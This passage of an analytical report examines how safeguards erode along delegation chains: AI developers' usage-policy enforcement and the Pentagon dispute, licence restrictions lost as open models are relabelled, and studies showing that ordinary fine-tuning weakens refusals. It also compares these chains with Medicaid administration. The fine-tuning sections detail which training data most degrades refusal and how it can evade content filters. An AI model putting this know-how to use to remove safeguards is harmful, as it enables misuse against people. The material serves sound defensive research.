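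Anthropic partly addresses this with verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which let users apply for adjusted safeguards if their legitimate specialist work triggers the filters. A consumer group that wants to buy a toy and test what it says to a child needs something simpler, such as a standing promise that no one will lose their account for good-faith testing.

### When the customer is stronger than the developer

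Suspension is a serious threat to a company like Belo but carries less weight with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February 2026.

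Courts have since split over two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

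The government's argument has some merit. Belo lost 15 hours of work, apparently because of a mistake, and an army that depended on the same model could lose much more. There is also a democratic objection to letting a company decide which lawful military operations its product may support.

A developer enforces its usage policy by training the model to refuse, monitoring traffic and withdrawing access. If a customer can treat these controls as a threat, the developer has only a written promise it cannot check. In Medicaid, the federal government sets the requirements and supplies most of the money, so states have reason to follow the rules. By contrast, an AI developer depends on its customers for money, and the largest of them can also regulate or blacklist it.

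Both OpenAI and Anthropic now allow separate arrangements with governments. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Customers need OpenAI's approval for national security work and must follow its principles on human judgement in the use of force and on mass domestic surveillance.

Such exceptions do not in themselves weaken a safeguard if the developer grants them freely, but a developer is less free to refuse when the customer can respond with a designation like the one Anthropic received. The exceptions are also hard for outsiders to examine. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* states that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply, so the public policy may not be the one that binds a particular customer.

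## Do use restrictions survive when open models are copied and relicensed?

Unlike an API provider, the publisher of an open-weight model cannot close a customer's account, so it usually puts its restrictions in a licence and relies on people who copy the model to pass them on. Two large audits found that most applications built on restricted models do not include the restrictions in their own licences. A third audit found that even simple credit notices rarely reach those applications.

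### How a licence is meant to travel

A licence is permission to use something on certain conditions. In a typical chain, someone publishes a dataset, a developer trains a model on it, a second developer fine-tunes that model, and a programmer builds the fine-tuned model into an application. Each of them is supposed to check the licences on whatever they use, follow the conditions, and pass on any that also apply to the next person.

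A use restriction bans certain purposes, such as harassment, surveillance or, in a non-commercial licence, making money. An attribution duty lets people use the work for any purpose as long as they keep the licence text and the notice naming the copyright holder. The most common "permissive" licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, mainly impose attribution duties. The Chinese developer Moonshot added a further attribution duty to the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 model. Willison (2026) quotes the clause, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name. Share-alike and "copyleft" licences require people to publish whatever they derive from the work on the same terms, but do not limit what the work can be used for.

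Licences that ban harmful uses are called behavioural-use licences. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. They found such licences on 12.1 percent of the models that had a licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that, measured by downloads, licences with use policies are replacing those without.

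Some of these licences contain a flow-down clause. One DeepSeek licence, reproduced in the licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreements and to notify later users.

Other restrictions never get into the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21.2 percent of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face referred to a use policy. Another 19.2 percent were Alibaba's Qwen models, whose description pages do not mention the usage policy Alibaba has for them. Most of the Qwen models carry the Apache licence, which grants broad rights and leaves little room for limits on use. Someone who reads the licence may never learn that the policy exists.

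### Restrictions lost between model and application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured what happens to licence terms, mostly use restrictions, when programmers build models into applications. They searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for Python files that named any of 9,112 popular models. They then analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model, and ran a scanner on each project's licence files.

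Researchers found that the model's licence conflicted with the application's in 35.5 percent of 362,424 model-to-application links, nearly always because the model had a restrictive licence and the application a permissive one. They call this licence drift. In 84.9 percent of the conflicts, the model had a behavioural-use licence and the application a permissive one.

| Model's licence | Main condition | Applications that kept the same type |
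|---|---|---|
| Behavioural-use | No use for listed purposes | 0.4% |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | Derived works on the same terms | 1.7% |
| Copyleft | Derived works on the same terms, more strictly | 25.3% |
| Permissive | Keep the licence text and notice | 91.9% |

The 35.5 percent probably overstates how many cases are clear breaches. An MIT label on a GitHub project may cover only the programmer's own code, while the model stays on Hugging Face under its original licence and downloads when someone runs the program. Jewitt and colleagues still count this as a conflict, because they found that AI licences commonly require applications to include the original terms. When they used the European Commission's compatibility rules instead, which don't cover AI licences in this way, the rate fell to 3.2 percent. Even so, someone who reads only the application's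 licence will not learn that some uses of the model are prohibited.

### Permissive labels without the paperwork

Applications usually keep a permissive label but rarely keep the notices it requires. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) audited 28,724 supply chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had one of three permissive licences. It looked only at attribution duties.

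Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8 percent lacked the licence text, as did 96.5 percent of the datasets but only about 8 percent of the applications. The habit of including a licence with code has not carried over to models. Big organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed publishers on Hugging Face, seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

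The researchers then took the few datasets and models with complete paperwork and looked for the same notices in the models and applications built from them. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (27.59 percent), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75 percent). The sample of datasets is small. The figure for applications is also less certain because a program that only loads a model from Hugging Face may not be redistributing it, and so may not owe a notice.

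### Licence laundering

Jewitt, Li and colleagues followed 232,270 chains from dataset to application in *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026). They use "licence laundering" to mean either putting a definite licence on work derived from material that had none, or replacing one type of licence with another.

In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Of the remaining 87,639 chains, 37.5 percent lost at least one type of licence. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1 percent of the time, while every type with heavier obligations survived less than 7 percent of the time.

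That last figure mixes use restrictions with share-alike duties. Only 4.2 percent of behavioural-use licences, the kind that ban harmful purposes, survived the step from model to application. The code-writing model StarCoder has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a known licence dropped it. The 4.2 percent is higher than the 0.4 percent in the 2025 audit, but the samples differ. The later study could include only models whose publishers declare their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face.

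One of the chains includes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model that programs use to compare the meaning of sentences. Its publisher lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared licence, which by default leaves all rights with their creators, and three have share-alike terms. The publisher labelled the model Apache 2.0, which reflects neither the missing permissions nor the share-alike terms. The February audit found that the model also lacked the text of the Apache licence. On GitHub, 1,656 applications use the model. A programmer who checks the label would think the model is free to reuse, and would have to look up 21 datasets to discover the problem. How serious the problem is depends partly on whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, which courts have not settled.

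In another case, an application called ai-gradio uses the model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, whose licence forbids commercial use. The application declares no licence, so a business that adopts it gets no warning of the restriction.

These chains leave out the step from one model to another, where licence terms are also lost. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, analysed 908,449 related models. In 8.05 percent of fine-tuning links, the developer had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, for example by relabelling a version of Meta's Llama 3 as Apache 2.0. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, had already found a general drift towards permissive and copyleft licences among 1.86 million models. Both results cover several kinds of restriction.

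Missing licence labels were much more common than changed ones. Han and colleagues found no licence on 56.67 percent of adapters, which are small add-ons that modify a model, compared with 4.49 percent of the models they modify. A missing licence is less serious on an adapter because it works only with its original model, and people who download that model can still see its licence. Merged models, which combine the parameters of several others, are harder to check. NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, for example, lists three parents but has 19 ancestors, including one whose licence bars commercial use.

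### Why the terms get lost

On Hugging Face, a licence is usually just a label that the uploader enters at the top of the model's description page. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned version creates a new page and can leave the label blank or pick the wrong one. Even full licence texts depend on careful editing. In *Update LICENSE*, the user linzhao-amd changed the copyright holder in one file on the site from DeepSeek to another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI.

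Some developers may sincerely believe the new licence label is correct. Han and colleagues suggest that developers who have spent money and used private data on fine-tuning come to see the result as entirely their own. Jewitt and colleagues think programmers often choose a permissive licence, or none, when they can't satisfy the original terms. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study asked developers about their reasons.

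Software companies catch many licensing mistakes with scanners such as Black Duck and FOSSology, which check the list of packages a program depends on. A model may not be on that list, because a program can load it with a single line of code. The scanners also cannot enforce a ban on surveillance or harassment because, as McDuff and colleagues point out, they can show that a project contains licensed code but may not show how people use it. So a programmer who drops a use restriction usually gets no warning, and neither do the application's users.

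### Would the restrictions bind anyone?

Even a correct licence label might not help a developer enforce use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that such restrictions on AI models may be very hard to enforce under US law. Traditional open-source licences rely on copyright, which protects expression by human authors. But an automated process produces a model's parameters, and they are arguably functional rather than expressive. If copyright does not cover the parameters, people do not need a copyright licence to copy them.

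The developer could still rely on contract law, but someone who downloads the model from a third party may have no agreement with the developer. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material not protected by copyright.

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, although people had openly used image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued companies over such images, but under California's business law. The lack of lawsuits by developers only weakly supports the legal argument, since they may have had other reasons not to sue.

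Even if the restrictions are this hard to enforce, dropping them could matter even more if no copyright protects the model. A copyright owner can object to unauthorised copying even if the person who copied the model saw the wrong licence label. Without copyright, a restriction carries over only if each recipient agrees to it, so one uploader who leaves it out may free everyone who gets the model from them.

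Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who reuse a model without the required attribution notices may lose the licence's protection and face an ordinary copyright claim. If copyright does not cover the model's parameters, that risk is much smaller for models, though it remains for datasets and code.

Chae and colleagues accept much of this criticism and propose licences designed for open models, with the use policy built in. They note that a policy that developers only link to on a web page is unlikely to bind users in US courts, which look for real consent or clear notice. Better licences would strengthen a developer's case against people who accept them, but would help less against someone who downloads a relabelled copy from another site.

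*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that licences can express expectations about responsible use but need wider accountability and oversight. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. For serious harms, a ban is the stronger approach because it applies to users whichever licence label they saw. Legislation can also support a licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to bind licensees by contract to preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If the developer revokes the licence, the Act itself requires the licensee to stop using the model.

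### Tools for tracking licences

The 2025 audit came with a prototype tool, LicenseRec, that looks for conflicts and recommends compatible licences. It found at least one suitable licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and applications, so most of the labels could be corrected, but the researchers did not test whether programmers would do so. Han and colleagues built an interactive map that traces a restriction back to the model it came from. They demonstrated it on the Llama family but did not report testing it with developers.

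In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present LiAgent, a tool that uses language models to work out what each licence allows, forbids and requires. They reported 60 of the conflicts it found to the developers of active, popular projects. Developers confirmed 11 and rejected nine, and had not responded to the other 40 when the paper was written.

Developers had fixed eight of the confirmed conflicts, seven of which involved use restrictions (four behavioural-use licences and three bans on commercial use). A direct warning can therefore get some developers to correct a licence. But the trial was small, had no comparison group, and did not examine whether anyone then used a model differently.

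Finding banned uses is harder, and McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Watermarks in a model's output, or a hidden fingerprint in the model itself, could help identify the model behind a harmful product, but someone would still have to notice the product and report it. McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers will instead try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks, which would build the restriction into the model as well as the licence.

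## What does fine-tuning do to the safeguards trained into a model?

A restriction trained into a model remains when someone copies the model without its licence file, but further training can weaken it. Since 2023 researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned chat models on ordinary data, such as general questions and answers, and many of those models then refused fewer harmful requests. People can also remove a model's refusals on purpose, but a company that only wants to adapt a model to its own work is a harder case for a delegation chain, because it may not notice that the model now refuses less.

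### What fine-tuning optimises

Someone who fine-tunes a model supplies examples, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as finding the change Δθ to the model's parameters θ that minimises this sum over all the examples:

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

In example i, uᵢ is the user's request, sᵢ is any standing instruction that comes with it, and aᵢ is the desired answer. p is the probability that the model gives exactly that answer. An answer with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the sum, which makes the desired answers more likely.

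The sum covers only the new examples. If a company trains a model on cooking questions, the sum is the same whether or not the model would still refuse to help with fraud. The same parameters produce both the recipes and the refusals, so a change that makes the model more likely to answer cooking questions may also make it more likely to answer any other request. The formula doesn't determine whether this happens, so researchers have to test for it.

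### Counting the answers

Researchers usually measure a model's safeguards by the share of harmful test requests it answers. They send the same requests before and after fine-tuning, and use a second language model to judge whether each reply gives the help requested. Many papers call this share the "attack success rate", even when no one is attacking the model.

Suppose a company tests a model with 200 harmful requests, then fine-tunes one copy on customer emails and another on product manuals.

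| Model (invented figures) | Requests answered | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Tuned on emails | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| Tuned on manuals | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |

The standard error of a rate p from n requests is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.5 percentage points for the model tuned on emails. That model's rate rose by 12 points, which is much too large an increase to attribute to the choice of test requests. But the 3-point gap between the two tuned models is smaller than its standard error of about 3.4 points, so the company could not conclude that the manuals were safer training data.

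These intervals don't account for the judge's mistakes or variation between training runs. Judges also apply different standards, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that absolute rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable. A change within one experiment is therefore more informative than a comparison of rates across papers.

### Damage from ordinary data

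Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat in 2023. They wrote 330 harmful requests based on uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited, so their test measured fairly directly whether a tuned model still followed its developer's rules. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that received the worst score.

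After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, that share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly weakened the safeguards slightly less. The researchers used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2, and more aggressive settings generally made the results worse. Malware and fraud were among the categories where refusals weakened most.

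*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models. The training data came from Alpaca, Dolly and sets of coding instructions, school maths problems and medical exam questions. Most versions used LoRA, which needs relatively little computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for weakened refusal.

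| Original model | Harmful requests answered before tuning | LoRA versions with weakened refusal | Range among those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0% to 59.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2% to 91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1% to 23.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8% to 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3% to 33.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2% to 35.8% |
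| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2% to 21.9% |

How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca weakened it in all 21 LoRA versions of these seven models, Dolly in 18 and the coding instructions in 15. The maths and medical questions mostly did not weaken it, although the maths problems raised the share of harmful requests that OLMo answered by 23 to 35 percentage points. Training all the parameters of two models weakened refusal more than LoRA did, and left them answering 41 to 84 percent of the harmful requests.

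A company that trains a model on a narrow task may therefore lose very little of its safeguards, but it cannot be sure without testing the trained model. The largest Qwen model was also affected less than the smallest, which is mildly encouraging, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

### When the same training gives different results

Testing a single fine-tuned model once can give a misleading result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either the Alpaca or the Dolly dataset, saved the models after each of five passes through the data, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests.

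Safety fell in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model answered 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Results also varied within a single model when the researchers tested it repeatedly with some randomness in its wording. One response scolded the user for asking for an insult about Asian students, while another contained a xenophobic insult.

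The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but it links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without that training. Those versions probably refused few requests even before fine-tuning, so the study is better evidence about unstable measurements than about lost safeguards. Cao and colleagues started from chat models with safety training and saw the same instability. Changing the seed moved the rate by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

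A model can also answer an unsafe request with harmless text. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative, one tuned model made a harmless remark about the economy and another produced a stream of abuse, and the benchmark counted both responses as failures.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Evidence from 2026 suggests that fine-tuning weakens refusals by making a model more compliant in general, rather than by erasing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama-3-8B before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate inside the tuned model, but its general tendency to comply had increased.

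Cao and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores how harmful a request looks. They trained the probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to all 138 tuned versions. Using the activity at the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that answered 91.7 percent of the harmful ones.

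The change appeared a few steps later, at the last position before the model begins its answer. In the versions with weakened refusal, the gap between harmful and harmless requests at that point had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size, compared with 87 percent in the others. Within each model, the versions that had lost more refusals generally had smaller gaps.

A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shrinking gap causes the lost refusals. Their probes were also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. Still, the result suggests that repairing a model may only require restoring the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view using a different method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that 100 harmless examples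 could disrupt this link and that a few safety examples could restore refusals.

### Why harmless examples can do damage

Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained the model on those answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than the one they trained on the datasets' original answers. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from teaching the model to answer in a new way rather than from the training process itself.

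*Safety Offset Learning*, published in October 2026, gives a more specific account. Wang, Hu and colleagues first trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. A judge scored their replies to harmful requests from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit help. On AdvBench, a standard list of such requests, the averages were between 1.00 and 1.13, so training on ordinary data had barely weakened the models' refusals. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' results for Alpaca, since both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B. The teams used different versions of the dataset, numbers of examples and scoring methods, and neither tested which of these explains the gap.

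Fine-tuning seriously damaged safeguards when it trained a model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Models trained to answer such harmless requests also became more likely to answer harmful ones, though only under some conditions. One comparison used four datasets with the same 100 harmless answers. The average harm score after training was 1.07 when the original model had refused 6 percent of the training requests, and 2.03 when it had refused 88 percent.

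The researchers built this data to provoke refusals, so their results do not show how often a company's own data would have the same effect. The effect could plausibly occur by accident, for example if a hospital trained a model to stop refusing legitimate questions about overdoses. Screening the data for harmful content might not prevent it, since a content filter flagged no examples in the researchers' main dataset, which substantially weakened refusals.

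Safeguards can also weaken further as fine-tuning continues. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (May 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Its parameters moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful answers would move them. Its safety score fell from about 5 to 4 at first, then dropped below 1. Someone who tested the model early and found only a small decline could easily have thought it safe to continue.

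### Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face

Laboratory experiments use a few standard datasets, while people who publish models on Hugging Face use many kinds of data. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public models derived from two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and a few derived from larger models with 8 and 27 billion parameters. Their 15 benchmarks covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests and general ability.

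The average safety score fell in two of the four groups of models and rose slightly in the other two. On a scale from 0 to 100, it fell by 4.9 points among the eight small Llama models and by 2.3 points among the four models with 27 billion parameters. General ability fell in all four groups, by between 8.5 and 13.4 points. The small Qwen models also refused many more harmless requests than their parent model did.

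One of the eight Llama models behind the average fall of 4.9 points is the version Meta released before instruction training, which is not a fine-tuned descendant of the chat model. Without it, the average fall is about 3.1 points. The Llama chat model scored only 55.8 for safety, so its descendants' scores had less room to fall than those of models fine-tuned from a well-defended one.

The sample cannot show how common the problem is on Hugging Face, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models with varied purposes and deliberately included some that their publishers had made unsafe. Changes in score ranged from a 13.5-point loss for a coding model to an 18.5-point gain for a model that calls software tools. The publishers' own safety notes did not reliably predict the scores. A company choosing a model would have to test it, just as it would have to check the licence label.

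The scores are uncertain because three language models judged each reply, and all three agreed only 22.4 percent of the time. Han and Takahashi used the majority verdict and treat the exact point differences as rough.

### Filtering the training data

Removing the riskiest examples before training can limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues' filter, DataShield, estimates how strongly each example would push a model towards compliance. They took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, discarded the riskiest 20 percent and trained on the rest. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered on one of their three benchmarks.

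| Model and data | Original model | Tuned on all the data | Tuned after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

Filtering improved safety in every case, but only the first model in the table came close to its original safety. After filtering, the two models trained on Dolly still answered about half of the harmful requests. Filtering also removes a fifth of the training data, which a company with a small specialised dataset may not want to lose. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so an API customer could not run it without the provider's help.

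Wang, Zhang and colleagues rank every fine-tuning example by risk instead of setting a single cutoff. Qwen3-8B answered 71 percent of harmful requests after training on the 1,000 riskiest examples in the Dolly dataset, and under 3 percent after training on the 1,000 least risky. Rankings from this model also predicted which data would weaken the safeguards of a version four times its size. A provider could therefore screen data with a small model before paying to train a large one.

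Another option is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 of them into GPT-3.5 Turbo's Alpaca data. The share of replies with the worst score fell from 31.8 percent to about 20 percent, still well above the original 5.5 percent. Adding 1,000 examples worked no better than adding 250.

### Patching a model after tuning

A company that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model cannot filter training data it has never seen, but it can apply a patch that strengthens refusals without further training. Han and Takahashi compared three patches on the eight small Llama models. Their own patch (SDA) and an earlier one (RESTA) make a fixed change to the model's parameters, while SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs.

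| Patch | Safety score | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

SDA produced the largest safety gain, and RESTA had the mildest side effects. SafetyLock made the models refuse many more harmless requests, which could tempt a company to switch it off. The general ability scores are a poor measure of whether the patches reduced ability, because the unpatched models averaged only 7.3 out of 100 and could not have scored much lower.

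SDA's drawbacks were clearer on the models with 27 billion parameters. Safety improved by 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. On the models with 8 billion parameters, safety improved by only 1.3 points and acceptance of harmless requests fell by 4.4. Some of the measured changes may matter little in practice, since in a few cases the judges changed their verdict on a reply whose opening had barely changed.

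### Checks by the provider

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the provider can test the result before anyone uses it. The best evidence that such testing helps comes from Fraser and colleagues, who tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025. After training on the same Alpaca and Dolly data that had made the open models more harmful, GPT-4o-mini answered fewer unsafe requests than before. There was a reference to a safety evaluation in OpenAI's training log. Two years earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo had become much less safe after training on similar data through the same company's service.

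The comparison is suggestive, but the models and tests differed. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI preserved the refusals in the model's parameters or blocked harmful requests some other way. The checks also disrupted the research. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark questions, and they had to finish the experiment without those questions.

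*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes a more thorough check than counting refusals. An AI agent receives the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then rates the risk from 0 to 10. It considers whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests and, if not, whether its answers are specific enough to be dangerous. The provider still has to decide which score should block a release.

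In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) compare the internal activity of the original and tuned models on general text, so an auditor does not need the training data. They report 85 percent accuracy in detecting the side effects of harmless fine-tuning. Their method runs about 200 million tokens, or pieces of text, through both models. The probes that Cao and colleagues used need much less computation, with only one pass per test request, and they ranked the tuned versions of a model fairly well by how much refusal each had lost. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a provider has but its customers usually do not.

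None of these experiments tested a current frontier model. The only commercial models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are now several generations old. Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, but most of the other results come from open models with 8 billion or fewer. Cost is one reason. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), a study of risks from cheaper fine-tuning methods, ruled out substantially larger models because renting enough computing power would have been too expensive. A frontier developer can afford such tests and could publish how often its models refuse harmful requests before and after a customer's ordinary fine-tuning.

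## Do the two chains fail for the same reasons?

A company can accidentally weaken a chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary questions, and Illinois officials renewed whole households together because they misread a rule. But Tennessee left faults in place for years after learning about them. The two best-known theories of delegation each explain some of these failures.

### Conflicting interests and long chains

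Principal-agent theory, which economists developed in the 1970s, is about someone (the principal) who relies on someone else (the agent) to act for them. Problems arise when the agent wants something different and the principal can't see everything the agent does. The principal has less need to watch an agent who shares their aims, and can reward or punish the agent appropriately if they see everything the agent does.

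Much of what goes wrong in both chains fits this theory. A state saves its share of the cost when it wrongly removes someone from Medicaid, and CMS relies heavily on what the state reports. A toy maker wants to sell toys, and OpenAI may not be able to tell from a request that the user is a child. Some organisations are both agent and principal. Tennessee, for example, is CMS's agent and Deloitte's principal, so CMS learns about the code through two organisations with their own priorities.

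But the theory usually assumes that agents know what they are doing. Illinois was not concealing anything and had no conflict of interest to correct, though a larger penalty might have made the state check its reading of the rule.

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) explains how a policy can fail even when people agree on it. They studied a federal programme that promised Oakland, California, $23 million in public works and business loans to create about 3,000 jobs. Three years later, the programme had spent about $3 million. Nearly everyone involved supported its aim, but it needed some 70 separate agreements. Even with a 95 percent chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all 70 would be under 3 percent.

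The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard. If each of n independent steps preserves a requirement with probability p, the requirement survives all of them with probability pⁿ. For five steps, that probability is 0.77 when p is 0.95 and 0.33 when p is 0.80. The five steps might be a state's reading of a federal rule, the state's written specification, the contractor's code, the testing and the caseworker's use of the result.

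These probabilities are invented, and real steps can be very unequal. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 4.2 percent of behavioural-use licences survived the step from model to application. If a chain had four other steps, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability of surviving all five would be about 3 percent. Removing one of the four would barely raise it, so a chain's length can matter much less than its weakest step.

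### When failures arrive together

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. In practice, one contractor serves many states and one base model serves many apps, so the same mistake can appear in many places at once.

In the survey by Tolbert and colleagues, 16 states were keeping Deloitte. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of a particular fault. If they all write their software separately, an average of 1.6 states will have the fault, and it is almost impossible for all 16 to have it. If they all run identical code, the average is still 1.6, but there is a 90 percent chance that no state has the fault and a 10 percent chance that every state does.

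Medicaid systems fall between these extremes, since states that start with the same code often change it. In *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported wrongful denials in Michigan, another state that uses Deloitte. The shared contractor doesn't prove that Michigan and Tennessee had the same defect, but it gives other Deloitte customers reason to check for it.

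Apps that call the same version of a model through an API have more in common because they use the same parameters. This is why custom GPTs by unrelated builders could break OpenAI's policy in similar ways. Sharing a model also makes repairs easier, since the developer can improve it for every app. A Medicaid contractor usually has to repair each state's version separately, and the publisher of an open-weight model can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

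Shared mistakes also undermine backup checks. If two independent checks each miss 10 percent of errors, only 1 percent get past both. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, as many as 10 percent do. A mistaken specification, like the one in Illinois, leads the programmer and the tester to miss the same errors.

### Six points of comparison

| Point | Medicaid | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the requirement | Detailed regulations, but some states still misread them | Broad policies that often leave "human review" undefined |
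| Translation into code or parameters | Programmers write rules that others can trace | Training creates tendencies that outsiders mostly have to test for |
| Incentives | States save money when they wrongly remove people | Developers earn money from the customers they police |
| What the upper level can see | State reports, audits and complaints | API traffic, but little about the product, and nothing from private copies of open models |
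| Power to sanction | CMS can withhold money and order repairs | API providers can close accounts, but publishers of open models cannot |
| Complaints to someone who can act | Enrollees can ask for a hearing and go to court | Users can complain to the seller or developer, usually with no right to a decision |

The two chains are most alike in their incentives and in how little people at the upper level can see. In both, the body that set the safeguard often learns of a failure from outsiders, such as advocates or a consumer group.

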